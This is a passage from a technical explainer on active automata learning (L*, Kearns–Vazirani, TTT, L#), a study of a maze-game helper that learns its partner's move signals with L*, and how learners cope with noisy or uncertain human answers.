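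The bound for binary search comes from University of Oxford lecture notes. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* proves the bound for L#, a newer algorithm, in Agda, a program that checks every step of a proof. The L# bound includes equivalence queries and applies to Mealy machines, so the gap between 660 and 727 doesn't mean that L# is slower.

The original L* always adds a suffix by putting one symbol in front of an existing suffix, and the proof that the hypothesis agrees with the table relies on this. A suffix cut from a counterexample by binary search may not be related to the others in this way, and the hypothesis can then disagree with the table. The Oxford notes give an example of this, although Easwaran argues that the two still agree. The target is the set of words over *a* and *b* in which the number of *b*s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. After the counterexample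 *bbb*, the table has the prefixes ε and *b* and the suffixes ε and *bb*, and one of its cells records that *bbb* belongs to the language. The hypothesis built from this table has two states, neither of them accepting, so it rejects *bbb*.

The algorithm still terminates, because *bbb* can serve as a counterexample a second time. But the learner should check a new hypothesis against the answers it already has before asking a person to judge it. Isberner and Steffen (2014), in *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning*, write that the binary search can be tricky to implement correctly and that its correctness has sometimes been disputed. One way to avoid implementation errors is to generate the program from a formal proof, as OCaml's *lstar-rocq* does for L*.

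### Trees instead of tables

With a table, the learner tries every suffix on every row, even when one answer is enough to identify the state. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a decision tree in their textbook *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*. Each branching point in the tree contains a suffix, and each leaf is a state. To find which state a history leads to, the learner starts at the top of the tree, asks about the history followed by the suffix there, and takes the branch for the answer. It repeats this at each branching point until it reaches a leaf.

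For the cup and kettle, the top of the tree contains ε, so the learner first asks whether the history already fulfils the intent. If it does, the history belongs to state 11 and no further question is needed. If not, the learner tries the suffix *k*, which separates state 01 from state 00. Building the automaton this way requires asking about 9 words instead of 11, because *ckck* and *ckkk* are no longer needed. The reduction grows with the number of suffixes. But an inconsistency that would be visible in a table can go unnoticed in a tree, so the learner may go through more wrong hypotheses. It can often correct them by reusing an old counterexample.

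Neither the tree nor the binary search shortens the questions. In the example with the recording, the new suffix was 32 seconds of handling the kettle, although a single *k* would have separated the same states. The person has to imagine those 32 seconds to fill half of the cells in the resulting table. The TTT algorithm, which also uses a tree, removes this redundancy by keeping its suffixes as short as it can. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) choose it for a monitor that may run for days before it detects a discrepancy and then returns an extremely long counterexample. A helper that watches someone at home could also run for days and then return a counterexample that long.

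### L#

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, an algorithm that looks for proof that histories differ, whereas L* groups histories whose rows look the same. L# stores every answer it receives in a tree of observed words. Two points in this tree are "apart" if the learner has tried the same continuation from both and got different results. After the counterexample *ck*, for example, ε and *c* are apart because the continuation *k* fails after one and succeeds after the other.

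The learner keeps a set of points that are all apart from each other, so each must be a separate state. It then examines the points one step beyond them, and any point that is apart from every known state is a new state. If a point could still be either of two known states, the learner takes a continuation that separates those two and tries it from that point. Any answer rules out at least one of them. Before each equivalence query, the learner also checks the hypothesis against the whole tree, which catches contradictions like the one in the Oxford example.

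L# learns Mealy machines, so the teacher reports an output after every symbol instead of one verdict at the end. A person acting as the teacher would follow a scene and say at each step whether the task is done yet. Four such scenes, *kk*, *cck*, *ckck* and *ckkk*, would cover the 11 verdicts in the cup-and-kettle table, although the learner couldn't know at the start which four it would need. The learner can also choose the next step in a scene based on the answers so far. In one of the paper's examples, this lets it use a single extended query to identify which of five states it has reached, while fixed continuations would take at least two.

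Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, repeating each experiment 100 times. With these adaptive questions, L# was among the fastest algorithms on every model, while L* with binary search did worst in the learning phase. The number of queries was between |Σ|n and 4|Σ|n. For the largest model, with 66 states and 13 symbols, that is 858 to 3,432 queries, whereas |Σ|n², the main term in the worst-case bound, is 56,628. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, by Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, also reports that L# needs fewer queries than other leading algorithms on a large set of benchmarks.

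These savings are in membership queries. L# can still need up to n − 1 equivalence queries, like L*. When Vaandrager and colleagues included the effort of testing the hypotheses, all the algorithms needed similar total effort, because testing accounted for most of it. In addition, all of the targets were programs. For a person with a three-state intent, the choice of algorithm may save only a few questions, unless the counterexamples are long.

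### What current libraries use

The two main libraries let the user choose among several algorithms. DES-Lab's *AALpy*, a Python library now at version 1.6.2, includes L*, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm and L# for deterministic automata. Its introductory example uses Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, with a comment that it mostly needs far fewer interactions than L*. According to DES-Lab's *Releases*, this is true on average for the version that processes counterexamples with Rivest and Schapire's method.

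LearnLib, which is written in Java, reached version 19.0.0 on 13 August 2026, according to MvnRepository. Its algorithms include L*, Kearns and Vazirani's, TTT and L#, but its overview lists L# only for Mealy machines. Someone who wants a plain DFA of an intent would have to use one of the others, or have the teacher give an output after every step. Frohme and colleagues' example processes counterexamples with binary search, the default. It also stores past answers so that the learner never repeats a question. Avoiding repetition matters more when a person answers the questions than when a program does, because a person may get annoyed or give a different answer.

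### What recent work adds

By 2026, much of the research had moved from reducing the worst-case number of queries to using other kinds of information. Stan and colleagues let the teacher answer "don't know" and also state that if one word belongs to the language, then so does another. Someone might be unsure whether *ck* counts when the kettle goes on an hour after the cup comes out, but be certain that if *ck* counts, so does *ckc*. The learner passes these constraints to a SAT solver, a program that fills the gaps in the table by searching for true-or-false values that satisfy all the constraints. This produces one automaton that fits the answers, though not necessarily the smallest. Stan and colleagues tested the method on formal verification problems, where the teacher is a program.

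In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026), Jasper Laumen, Leonne Snel and Frits Vaandrager look for the smallest automaton that accepts every word in one language and rejects every word in another. The automaton may accept or reject any other word. For an intent, the two languages could be the records that the person definitely approves of and those that they definitely don't, leaving out the cases they don't care about. According to the University of Twente's *Paper accepted at CAV'26* (2026), the algorithm clearly outperforms earlier ones on random and industrial benchmarks.

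A learner can also ask fewer questions if it starts with some information about the intent. Adaptive learners such as AL#, which *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* uses, build on models of similar systems, so a helper could start from one flatmate's tea automaton when learning another's. The variants of L# in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) assume that a certain error is permanent. They run each query one symbol at a time and stop when the error appears, because the remaining outputs are then known.

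The same reasoning works for success. If the learner knew that nothing can undo a finished task, then after the yes to *ck* it could fill in *ckc*, *ckk*, *ckck* and *ckkk* without asking, and the cup-and-kettle run would need 7 membership queries instead of 11. But this only works if the assumption is true. In the tea example, clearing the cup away undoes the task, and a learner that assumed nothing could undo it would never make the query that could reveal the mistake.

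## A complete case: a helper that learns its partner's signals in a maze game

A double tap on an empty cup is a signal, and a helper that responds to several signals needs one automaton for each response. In *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built such a helper for a maze game and used L* to learn its automata. The helper's partner is a program rather than a person. The study covers every step from choosing the alphabet to acting on the learned automata in thousands of games.

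### The game

Peaceable Kingdom's board game Gnomes at Night has a different maze on each side of its board. Magnets hold two gnome pieces together through the board, so they move as one. Each player sees only one side and is blocked only by the walls on that side, so one player can move the gnomes past a wall that blocks the other. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) turns the game into a computer testbed with a single token on a nine-by-nine grid.

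In the version for learning signals, only the seeker knows where the treasure is. The helper also doesn't know where the seeker's walls are, and the two players cannot talk. The seeker makes as many moves as it needs, and then the helper makes one. In the paper's example, the token starts inside a T-shaped enclosure on the seeker's side. The seeker cannot get the token out alone, but the helper has no wall at that spot and can free it by moving it one cell to the right. Later, the seeker needs one move down to get past another wall.

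On each turn, the helper has to work out which of four moves the seeker needs: right, up, left or down. The seeker's moves come from the same set, which is the alphabet. A word is a sequence of the seeker's moves, without their locations in the maze. A helper that learns the automata in one maze can therefore use them in another, as long as the seeker keeps the same signals.

The seeker knows its own walls and plans with a version of A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A planned path may cross the seeker's walls, since the helper might be able to carry the token across, but each crossing adds a fixed penalty. The seeker follows the path to the first wall, makes extra moves to signal which way the token has to go, and stops. Chen and colleagues give the example of a seeker that repeats "up, down" three times to request a move up.

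If the helper makes a different move from the one requested, the seeker records a wall on the helper's side at that spot, and its planner rules out that crossing from then on. This is correct if a wall blocked the requested move, but if the helper misread the signal, the seeker has recorded a wall that doesn't exist.

### Telling signals from ordinary moves

The seeker can signal only through its moves, so the helper has to tell which moves are signals and which just take the token somewhere. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of communication between programs that learn by trial and error, lists this ambiguity among the drawbacks of signalling through actions. Chen and colleagues deal with it by assuming that a seeker takes the shortest path when it needs no help, so any extra moves must be a signal.

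People seem to read one another's movements similarly. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted that people would see a movement as communicative if it was unlikely to serve a goal in the outside world, especially if it was repetitive. Several kinds of experiment supported the prediction, in communities with and without close ties to a market economy. According to *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, even infants look longer at inefficient actions than at efficient ones, and adults tend to assume that someone who moves inefficiently is moving for its own sake. These findings about how people interpret movements support the helper's rule, but they don't show that a person in the seeker's place would choose to signal this way.

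To find the extra moves, the helper draws a map of only the cells that the token visited during the seeker's turn. On this map, it computes the shortest path from the cell where the turn began to the cell where it ended, and then removes that path from the list of moves. Here are four invented turns:

| Seeker's moves | Shortest path on the map | Moves left over |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, down | right, right | up, down |
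| up, right, right, down (around a wall) | up, right, right, down | none |
| up, down | none, as the token is back where it started | up, down |
| right, left, up (after a dead end) | up | right, left |

In the first turn, the seeker goes right until it meets a wall, then steps up and back down. Two moves to the right would have brought the token to the same cell, so the helper treats "up, down" as the signal.

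The second turn shows why the map contains only visited cells. The helper cannot see the seeker's walls, so on a map of the whole grid the shortest path would again be "right, right". Removing that path from the seeker's walk around the wall would leave "up, down", the same as the signal in the first turn. In the fourth turn, the seeker goes into a dead end and comes back, and the helper mistakes the detour for a signal. A person might enter a dead end, though a program that knows its own walls has no reason to.

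When the moves of the shortest path are not consecutive in the turn, the leftover moves can form several segments. For example, the shortest path for the turn "right, up, down, right, left, right" is "right, right". If the helper matches each step of the path as early as it can, the segments "up, down" and "left, right" remain.

Some turns are ambiguous. "Right, left, right" could be a step to the right followed by the signal "left, right", or the signal "right, left" followed by a step to the right. The seeker program signals only after reaching a wall, so a fixed rule that removes the path from the front correctly gives the first reading. This helper would misinterpret someone who signalled before walking.

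### Learning one automaton for each move

The helper learns four automata, one for each move it can make. The automaton for "right" should accept exactly the segments that request a move to the right, and the other three work the same way. In Angluin's terms, the helper is the learner and the seeker is the teacher.

A membership query takes one exchange in the game. The seeker makes its moves, and the helper extracts the segments, then chooses and makes a move. If the seeker needed that move, the answer is yes, and the helper labels every segment from the turn as a positive example for that move's automaton and a negative example for the other three. If the answer is no, the helper labels the segments as negative examples for the automaton of the move it made.

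Suppose the wall is to the right of the token in the first invented turn, and "up, down" signals a move right. If the helper moves right, it gets four labels: "up, down" means right, and does not mean up, left or down. If it moves left, it gets only one label, that "up, down" does not mean left. A lucky guess gives the helper as much information as a well-founded one, because the answer depends only on which move the seeker needed.

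The learner in ordinary L* can ask about any string it chooses, such as "up, up, down", but the helper has to wait until the seeker happens to produce it. Chen and colleagues recorded 100 of the seeker's trajectories, ten in each of ten 9 × 9 mazes. They extracted the segments and applied the version of L* in *Inferrer*, a Python library that can learn from a set of example strings or by observing a target automaton.

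L* still has to fill every cell of its table, and Chen and colleagues don't say in their 2025 workshop paper what answer it gets for a segment that appears in none of the recordings. If the answer is no, the learner could reject valid signals. For example, suppose the signal is "up, down" repeated any number of times, but the recordings contain only one and two repetitions. The learner will then learn to reject three repetitions, even though that is a valid signal.

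Labelling all the segments of a turn together can also give the same segment contradictory labels. Suppose a turn leaves the segments "up, down", which requests a move to the right, and "left, right", which corrects a slip. A yes makes both of them positive examples for "right". If "left, right" is also the signal for a move up, it will later appear as a negative example for "right", and no automaton can fit both labels. The seeker program doesn't make slips, so the experiment could not show how often this would happen with a partner who does.

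The seeker also cannot answer an equivalence query, because its signals are part of its program and it has no automata to compare with the helper's. Instead, the helper stops after a fixed number of membership queries and treats its current automata as correct, which gives a much weaker guarantee than a teacher's confirmation would.

Learning was fast, averaging 0.358 seconds for "right", 0.167 for "left", 0.145 for "down" and 0.084 for "up" over ten runs on a laptop. But the learned automata did not exactly match the ones that the seeker's signals were meant to follow. To compare each pair, Chen and colleagues counted the words up to a given length that both automata accept, and divided by the number that at least one accepts. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, was 0.80 for "right", 0.67 for "left" and 0.58 for both "up" and "down".

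A similarity of 0.58 means that the two automata disagree on 42% of the listed words that at least one of them accepts, although the score depends on how long the listed words are. With a perfect teacher, all four scores would have been 1, so recordings with a cap on questions evidently did not fully substitute for one.

The scores don't show whether the learned automata accept too much or too little. In the game, an automaton that accepts too much gives the helper a reason to make the wrong move, while one that accepts too little can leave the helper with no reason to move at all.

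### Letting the automata vote

In a test game, the helper runs every segment from the seeker's turn through all four automata. Each acceptance counts as one vote for that automaton's move. The helper then sets the count to zero for any move that its own walls block, and makes the move with the most votes. If several moves tie, it picks one arbitrarily.

Take the invented turn that left the segments "up, down" and "left, right", and suppose that the helper has a wall to the right of the token:

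| Move | Accepts "up, down"? | Accepts "left, right"? | Votes | Votes after the wall check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | yes | yes | 2 | 0 |
| up | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| left | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| down | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The helper moves up. The seeker needed a move to the right, so it records a wall there on the helper's side. In this case the wall is real, and the seeker will plan a different route.

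Voting can make up for some mistakes in the automata. If one automaton wrongly accepts a segment, the other segments from the same turn can outvote it. But a turn often needs only one signal, and a single segment gives each move at most one vote. If two automata accept that segment, their moves tie and the helper has to choose between them at random.

The helper also cannot choose to stay where it is. If no automaton accepts any segment, or if the only move with votes is blocked, all four counts are zero. In the published pseudocode, all four moves then tie, including any blocked ones, so the check for walls has no effect and the helper is guessing.

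One could combine the four automata into a single machine instead of taking a vote, as with the tea automaton and the rule about never clearing a cup away. If each automaton had five states, the combined machine could have up to 5⁴ = 625, compared with 20 in total when the four run separately. The helper as a whole is a transducer, a machine that outputs moves instead of verdicts. Its output depends on everything the seeker did in its last turn, so it can respond differently to two visits to the same cell. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee that its moves are the best possible.

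### The results

Chen and colleagues tested three helpers on ten new 9 × 9 maze layouts and ten new 12 × 12 layouts. They used five treasure positions per layout, which made 50 configurations for each maze size. One helper moved essentially at random, one used the learned automata, and one received the seeker's request directly and carried it out. All three played with the same seeker program. Each helper played 100 games per configuration, or 5,000 per maze size. A game counted as a success if the token reached the treasure within 300 steps in the smaller mazes or 600 in the larger ones.

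| Measure | Helper | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | random | 28.62% | 17.70% |
| Games won | learned automata | 90.16% | 90.54% |
| Games won | direct request | 94.08% | 98.02% |
| Helper's walls in the seeker's memory | random | 23.27 | 40.35 |
| Helper's walls in the seeker's memory | learned automata | 11.79 | 12.18 |
| Share of those walls that were wrong | random | 32.38% | 44.39% |
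| Share of those walls that were wrong | learned automata | 14.17% | 17.42% |

The paper states that the learned helper improves success rates by 61.54% in the smaller mazes and 72.84% in the larger ones. These are percentage points. The labels in the paper's bar chart show success rates of 28.62% with the random helper and 90.16% with the learned one in the smaller mazes, and 17.70% and 90.54% in the larger ones. Chen and colleagues print the same labels in a shorter workshop version. The learned helper won about three times as many games as the random one in the smaller mazes and about five times as many in the larger ones. But the paper's percentages for the seeker's memory are relative. The "49.4%" reduction in remembered walls is the drop from 23.27 to 11.79.

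Games with the learned helper also took significantly fewer steps than games with the random helper, and significantly more than games with direct requests (p < 0.001 for both). Signalling takes moves, so games with direct requests should be shorter. The advantage over the random helper partly reflects the difference in success rates, because a game that runs to the limit counts as 300 or 600 steps.

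The automata were learned only from 9 × 9 mazes, but the helper did equally well in 12 × 12 mazes, which is consistent with leaving positions out of the alphabet. However, the two sizes are not equally hard, because the larger mazes had twice the step limit and only 1.8 times as many cells. With direct requests, the success rate was higher in the larger mazes.

### Why the random helper does so badly

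The random helper is a weak baseline, and the seeker's design makes it weaker. A helper that picks one of four moves at random makes the requested one about a quarter of the time, and after most of the other moves, the seeker adds a wall to its memory that may not exist. As a rough estimate from multiplying the averages in the table, the seeker ended up with about 7.5 nonexistent walls in a smaller maze and 18 in a larger one with the random helper, compared with about two in either size with the learned helper.

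Each nonexistent wall rules out a crossing the helper could have made. If such walls block every remaining route, the planner returns no path, even though the treasure is still reachable. Some of the gain in success rates therefore comes from the seeker treating random moves as evidence about walls. A seeker that repeated its request instead would probably have won more games with the same random helper, but the experiment didn't include one.

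*Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for the same game with a more cautious memory, which stores a probability for each move its partner might be able to make. The probability is α/(α + β), and both numbers start at 1, so it begins at 0.5. When the partner makes a move, the program raises α for that move. It also raises β for the other moves from that cell, but by a smaller amount, because the partner may just not have tried them. If that amount is 0.5, for example, one observation lowers the probability of an untried move from 0.50 to 1/2.5 = 0.40. With a memory like this, the seeker could misinterpret one of the helper's moves without giving up a crossing for the rest of the game.

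### How close the helper comes to direct communication

Chen and colleagues describe the learned helper as comparable to direct communication. Its success rate was 3.92 percentage points lower than with direct requests in the smaller mazes and 7.48 points lower in the larger ones, and neither difference was statistically significant (p > 0.1). But the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the two perform equally well. In the smaller mazes, the learned helper lost 492 games out of 5,000, compared with 296 for direct requests. In the larger mazes it lost 473, nearly five times the 99 lost with direct requests.

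The choice of test may explain why these gaps were not significant. Chen and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the order of the results but not the size of the differences between them. A loss of 7.48 points could mean that fewer than four of the 50 configurations fail in every game while the rest are unaffected. If the test ranked configurations by success rate, those few failures would hardly change the outcome, although they would matter a lot to anyone playing those configurations. Showing that the two helpers are equally good would require a different kind of test. Researchers would first choose a difference too small to matter, say two points, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

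The remaining gap could have several causes. Signalling uses up steps, so some games may reach the limit before the token reaches the treasure. The helper may divide a turn into the wrong segments. The learned automata also differ from the intended ones. A fourth helper that used the intended automata would have isolated the effect of imperfect learning. The experiment did not include one, although Chen and colleagues had these automata and used them to calculate the similarity scores. If such a helper had won 94% of the games in the smaller mazes, imperfect learning would account for almost the whole gap, whereas a win rate of 90% would mean it accounted for almost none.

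This fourth helper would also have provided a natural comparison with a hand-written model, because a designer who knows the signals well enough to program the seeker can write the four automata directly.

Two features of the game may explain how automata with a similarity of only 0.58 could win 90% of games. First, the similarity score weights every listed word equally, but the seeker produces only a few of them, so an automaton can be wrong about many words that never occur in the game and still recognise the ones that do. Second, the helper gets more than one chance, because a misread signal changes the seeker's route instead of ending the game. For the same reasons, neither the success rate nor the similarity score measures how often the helper interprets a signal correctly, which is what one would most want to know before giving it a new partner.

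### What would change with a person as the seeker

Chen and colleagues present the game as a model of a human seeker with an artificial helper, and list adapting the method to human interaction as future work. Their seeker's signals stay fixed throughout the recordings and test games. A person would have to invent signals and use them consistently, or learn a set that a designer had chosen. If the person changed a signal after the recordings, the helper's automata would be out of date, and the helper couldn't detect the change because it stops learning before the test games begin.

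In an appendix, Chen and colleagues argue that the helper remains effective when the seeker's route-finding is imperfect, since L* learns from whatever the seeker does. This claim has some support, because the helper compares the seeker's route only with other routes through the same cells, so a roundabout route that never doubles back has no extra moves that could look like a signal. But people double back when they change their minds or lose track of where they are. Those moves would look like signals, and any made during training would also become wrongly labelled examples.

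Two experiments with the same game give an idea of how people play it, though neither used L*. Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people, each of whom played five rounds with another person, with a program that could exchange written messages, or with the same program without messages. A language model sorted each message into one of a few categories, such as "left" or "reject". It chose the right category for 74.32% of the messages from games between two people. Teams with the messaging program took fewer turns than teams with the silent one in four of the five rounds. In the fifth round, a long wall cut off the treasure, and pairs of people did far better than teams with either program.

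Chen, Fried and Topcu suspect that this maze requires planning several moves ahead, and that single-move requests can't convey such a plan. The helper with the learned automata also responds to single-move requests. Its partner has a planner that can work out long routes alone, whereas a person might need to coordinate a whole sequence of moves with the helper.

The second experiment, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, involved 18 university students. Both players could see the treasure, and each could mark a path of cells for the other to follow. A program that considered the whole marked path won 10 more of its 54 games than one that followed a simple shortest-path rule, and 3 more than one that considered only one step of the path.

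Some participants also used the marks in a way the designers had not planned. When the token was trapped in a closed room, they marked the cells around the room to show that they were stuck, instead of repeatedly moving the token along the walls. A helper with four automata over the seeker's moves could not have understood this signal, because its alphabet has no symbol for a mark and none of its automata represents "I'm trapped".

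## Asking a person: yes-or-no questions, comparisons and mistakes

In the maze game, the helper's partner answered membership queries by continuing to play. To question a person directly, the helper has to turn each word into something the person can judge. For *cck*, it could ask, "You take out a cup, then another cup, and then put the kettle on. Is that what you wanted?" It could also show an animation, or carry out the steps in the kitchen and see whether the person objects.

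Each way of presenting a sequence to the person has a drawback. A description is quick to produce, but the person has to keep the whole sequence in mind, which gets harder as sequences get longer. An animation has to show details that the alphabet leaves out, such as which cup is used, and the person may judge those details instead of the sequence. If the helper carries out the steps, the person doesn't have to imagine anything, but someone has to return the kitchen to its starting state before the next question.

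Many of the questions are also odd, because L* joins every prefix in its table to every suffix, whether or not anyone would act that way. In three of the 11 words in the cup-and-kettle run, *kk*, *ckk* and *ckkk*, someone puts the kettle on two or three times in a row. For the empty word, the person answering has to say whether doing nothing counts. For the tea automaton, one of the first questions would be about *r*, clearing away a cup that nobody has taken out. A person could reasonably reply that this can't happen, but L* accepts only yes or no.

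A program can answer some of these questions itself. If the designer tells it that nobody can clear away a cup that isn't out, it can reject every word in which this happens. The automaton then needs an extra state for "something impossible has happened", but the person has fewer strange questions to answer.

### An early failure with human teachers

Kevin Lang and Eric Baum worked with neural networks, not automata, but their learner also asked membership queries. They first tested query learning on computer-generated target networks, which can classify any input correctly. In 1992, they reported that having people answer queries about handwritten digits led to the kind of problem Angluin had foreseen with X-rays.

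*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the attempt failed. The learner typically asked about images such as a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were very inconsistent. The paper adds that, according to cognitive psychology, people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends.

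The result only partly applies to L*. A person can recognise every step in the word *cck*, so it is not a blur. But a person can understand every step and still be unsure whether the whole sequence counts, and a learner's search tends to lead to such cases. Rivest and Schapire's binary search, for example, ends with two nearly identical words that should get different answers.

### What one wrong answer does

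Suppose the person in the cup-and-kettle example answers every question correctly except *cck*. They picture two cups on the counter, think "I only wanted one", and say no. The row for *cc* then becomes 00 instead of 01, which is the same as the row for ε. The table is still closed and consistent, so L* proposes this automaton:

| State | on *c* | on *k* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00: no cup yet | 01 | 00 | no |
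| 01: cup out, kettle to come | **00** | 11 | no |
| 11: cup, then kettle | 11 | 11 | yes |

Only the transition in bold is wrong. It makes a second cup cancel the first. A helper using this automaton would watch the person take out two cups, conclude that no cup was out, and fetch a third before putting the kettle on. The automaton rejects *cckc*, *cckk* and *kcck*, three of the 11 four-symbol words that fulfil the intent.

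This mistake is hard to spot because the automaton has the right number of states, and a reader could take the false rule for a real preference. A wrong yes to *kk* would be just as hard to spot, because L* would again return three states, with the rule that putting the kettle on once can replace taking out a cup. The wrong no to *ckck* in the earlier example is easier to notice because it produces a fourth state that the designer may not be able to explain.

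The next equivalence query could expose the mistake, but the original L* never takes back an answer. If the teacher returns *kcck* as a counterexample, the learner adds states that make room for both *kcck* and the wrong answer about *cck*. It is now learning a different language, which contains every word that fulfils the intent except *cck*. The smallest automaton for that language has seven states:

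| State | on *c* | on *k* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing has happened | exactly *c* | no cup yet | no |
| exactly *c* | exactly *cc* | done | no |
| exactly *cc* | cup out | exactly *cck* | no |
| exactly *cck* | done | done | no |
| no cup yet | cup out | no cup yet | no |
| cup out | cup out | done | no |
| done | done | done | yes |

The last three states are the original automaton. The first four track whether the record so far could still become *cck*, so that the automaton can reject only that word. In general, a wrong answer about a word with ℓ symbols can add as many as ℓ + 1 states. Even then the learner can't finish, because *cck* is still a counterexample and the table still records the answer "no".

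### Asking the same question again

If a person answers 5% of questions wrongly and the mistakes are independent, the probability that all 11 answers are right is 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. In the other 43% or so of runs, L* works from at least one wrong answer.

The learner can reduce these errors by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are, which has probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. All 11 majorities are then right with probability 0.99275¹¹, or about 0.92, but this takes 33 questions. The learner can skip asking a third time whenever the first two answers agree, which reduces the average to about 23 questions without changing the result.

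Repetition takes many more questions when the intent is more complicated. With 100 distinct words, asking about each one three times gives a 48% chance that the majority answer is right for every word. Asking five times raises the chance to 89%, but takes up to 500 questions.

The calculation also assumes that the person judges independently each time. This is reasonable if the mistakes come from slips of the finger or a badly transmitted signal. But someone who says no to *cck* because they picture unwanted cups will probably picture them again, and may also remember their earlier answer. Angluin and her co-authors call such errors persistent, and point out that repeating the question doesn't correct them. The learner needs information from other questions to find them.

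### How much persistent error L* can absorb

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, tested what happens if the learner carries on despite wrong answers. They generated 50 random automata with roughly 20 to 60 states and reversed a small share of the verdicts at random. Each verdict stayed the same if the learner asked again. The learner used Kearns and Vazirani's tree-based version of L* and looked for counterexamples by asking about random words, so some of its counterexamples were false too.

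| Verdicts reversed | Words the learned automaton misclassifies |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

When the teacher's error rate was below about 0.25%, the learned automaton was more accurate than the teacher's answers. Above that rate, it was less accurate, and at 1% it made more than twelve times as many errors as the teacher. A person who is wrong 5% of the time would be far above this threshold.

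The threshold may not apply to a small intent. These automata were much larger than the one for the cup and kettle, the random words had 99 symbols on average, and the learner could go through 250 rounds of revision. A run with 11 questions has fewer chances for error, although the previous example shows that a single error can be enough to make the result wrong.

In the same study, Ye and colleagues also tested errors that followed a rule, and the results are more worrying for human teachers. A counter went up or down with each symbol, and the teacher wrongly accepted any word that left the counter at zero or below. The learner did not filter out these errors at any of the levels tested, and its automaton was usually closer to the faulty teacher than to the original. People's mistakes may well follow rules too. Someone who loses track after the third step, or who dislikes any scene with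 clutter, makes the same kind of mistake each time, and L* can learn that mistake as part of the intent.

### Correcting answers with counterexamples

Angluin and her co-authors give a method that can recover from persistent errors, as long as the counterexamples are correct. The learner keeps a list of counterexamples and a list of answers to membership queries. If a word is already on the list of counterexamples, the learner uses that verdict instead of asking. When a new counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the learner discards its automaton and all the membership answers, keeps the counterexamples, and starts again.

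In the cup-and-kettle run, the teacher might return *cck* as soon as it sees the automaton in which a second cup cancels the first. The learner then discovers the wrong answer, restarts, and never asks about *cck* again. If the teacher returns other counterexamples instead, the learner may reach the seven-state automaton, where *cck* is the only counterexample left and the teacher has to return it. Each restart permanently removes at least one wrong answer, so with one wrong answer the learner restarts at most once.

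Angluin and her co-authors prove that this works for DFAs in polynomial time, even if an adversary chooses which answers are wrong. The running time depends on the size of the automaton, the length of the counterexamples, and the number and length of the wrongly classified words. In their proof, the learner asks all its questions again after a restart. If a person is answering, it would make sense to save the answers that nothing has contradicted.

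However, the method tolerates mistakes in answers to membership queries only by relying on perfect answers to equivalence queries, which are harder for people to answer. Angluin and her co-authors describe an alternative by Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld that doesn't need those perfect answers. It learns DFAs despite high rates of random persistent errors by comparing the answers to groups of related questions. Its result is only approximately correct, and the errors have to be random.

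### When a new answer contradicts an old one

A person may give two different answers to the same question. The original L* can't store the second answer, since each cell in its table holds one value, and it may already have built several states based on the first. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) solves this by storing the answers outside the learner. A separate component, the "reviser", keeps them in a tree and uses it to answer the learner's questions, asking the teacher only about words the tree doesn't cover.

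When a new answer contradicts one in the tree, the reviser keeps one of them and removes the other, along with anything that depended on it. The learner then starts again, but it gets most of its answers from the tree, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat them. The reviser can keep the most recent answer, which suits a person who has changed their mind, or the most frequent one, which suits a person who makes occasional mistakes.

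Ferreira and colleagues tested conflict-aware learning on 36 models of real software, with simulated noise that could change any symbol in the input or output. They compared it with the usual approach of repeating each question and passing the majority answer to an ordinary learner. Conflict-aware learning succeeded in 95.5% of runs and the usual approach in 79.5%, mainly because conflict-aware learning could work with fewer repetitions. But even its lowest setting asked each question at least five times. The cup and kettle would then take at least 55 questions, which a person would find tedious, although a program could answer them easily.

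The reviser also can't detect a wrong answer that nothing contradicts. If the person wrongly says no to *cck* and the learner never repeats the question, the error stays. Having the person give a verdict after every step of a scene, as in L#, can reveal more contradictions without adding questions. A later scene such as *cckc* then checks *cck* again partway through, and the person may not notice the repeat.

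### When the person doesn't know

Some questions have no right answer. A person may never have thought about whether *kk* counts, and if forced to choose, they will give an arbitrary answer that L* treats as a fact. Angluin and her co-authors therefore consider a teacher who may answer "I don't know". In one version, the final automaton may classify the words that got this answer either way, on the grounds that if a person can't say whether a blurred digit is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which the learner picks.

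They show that a general method for adapting any learner to "I don't know" answers can require many more questions. If a learner needs at most m questions when it gets full answers, the adapted learner needs at most 2^ℓ(m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1 when ℓ of the answers are "I don't know". For m = 13, the limit is 26 questions with one such answer and 90 with three. They also prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable for some kinds of target. It is avoidable for DFAs, because the learner can replace each "I don't know" with a guess and treat a wrong guess as one more error for the restarting method to correct.

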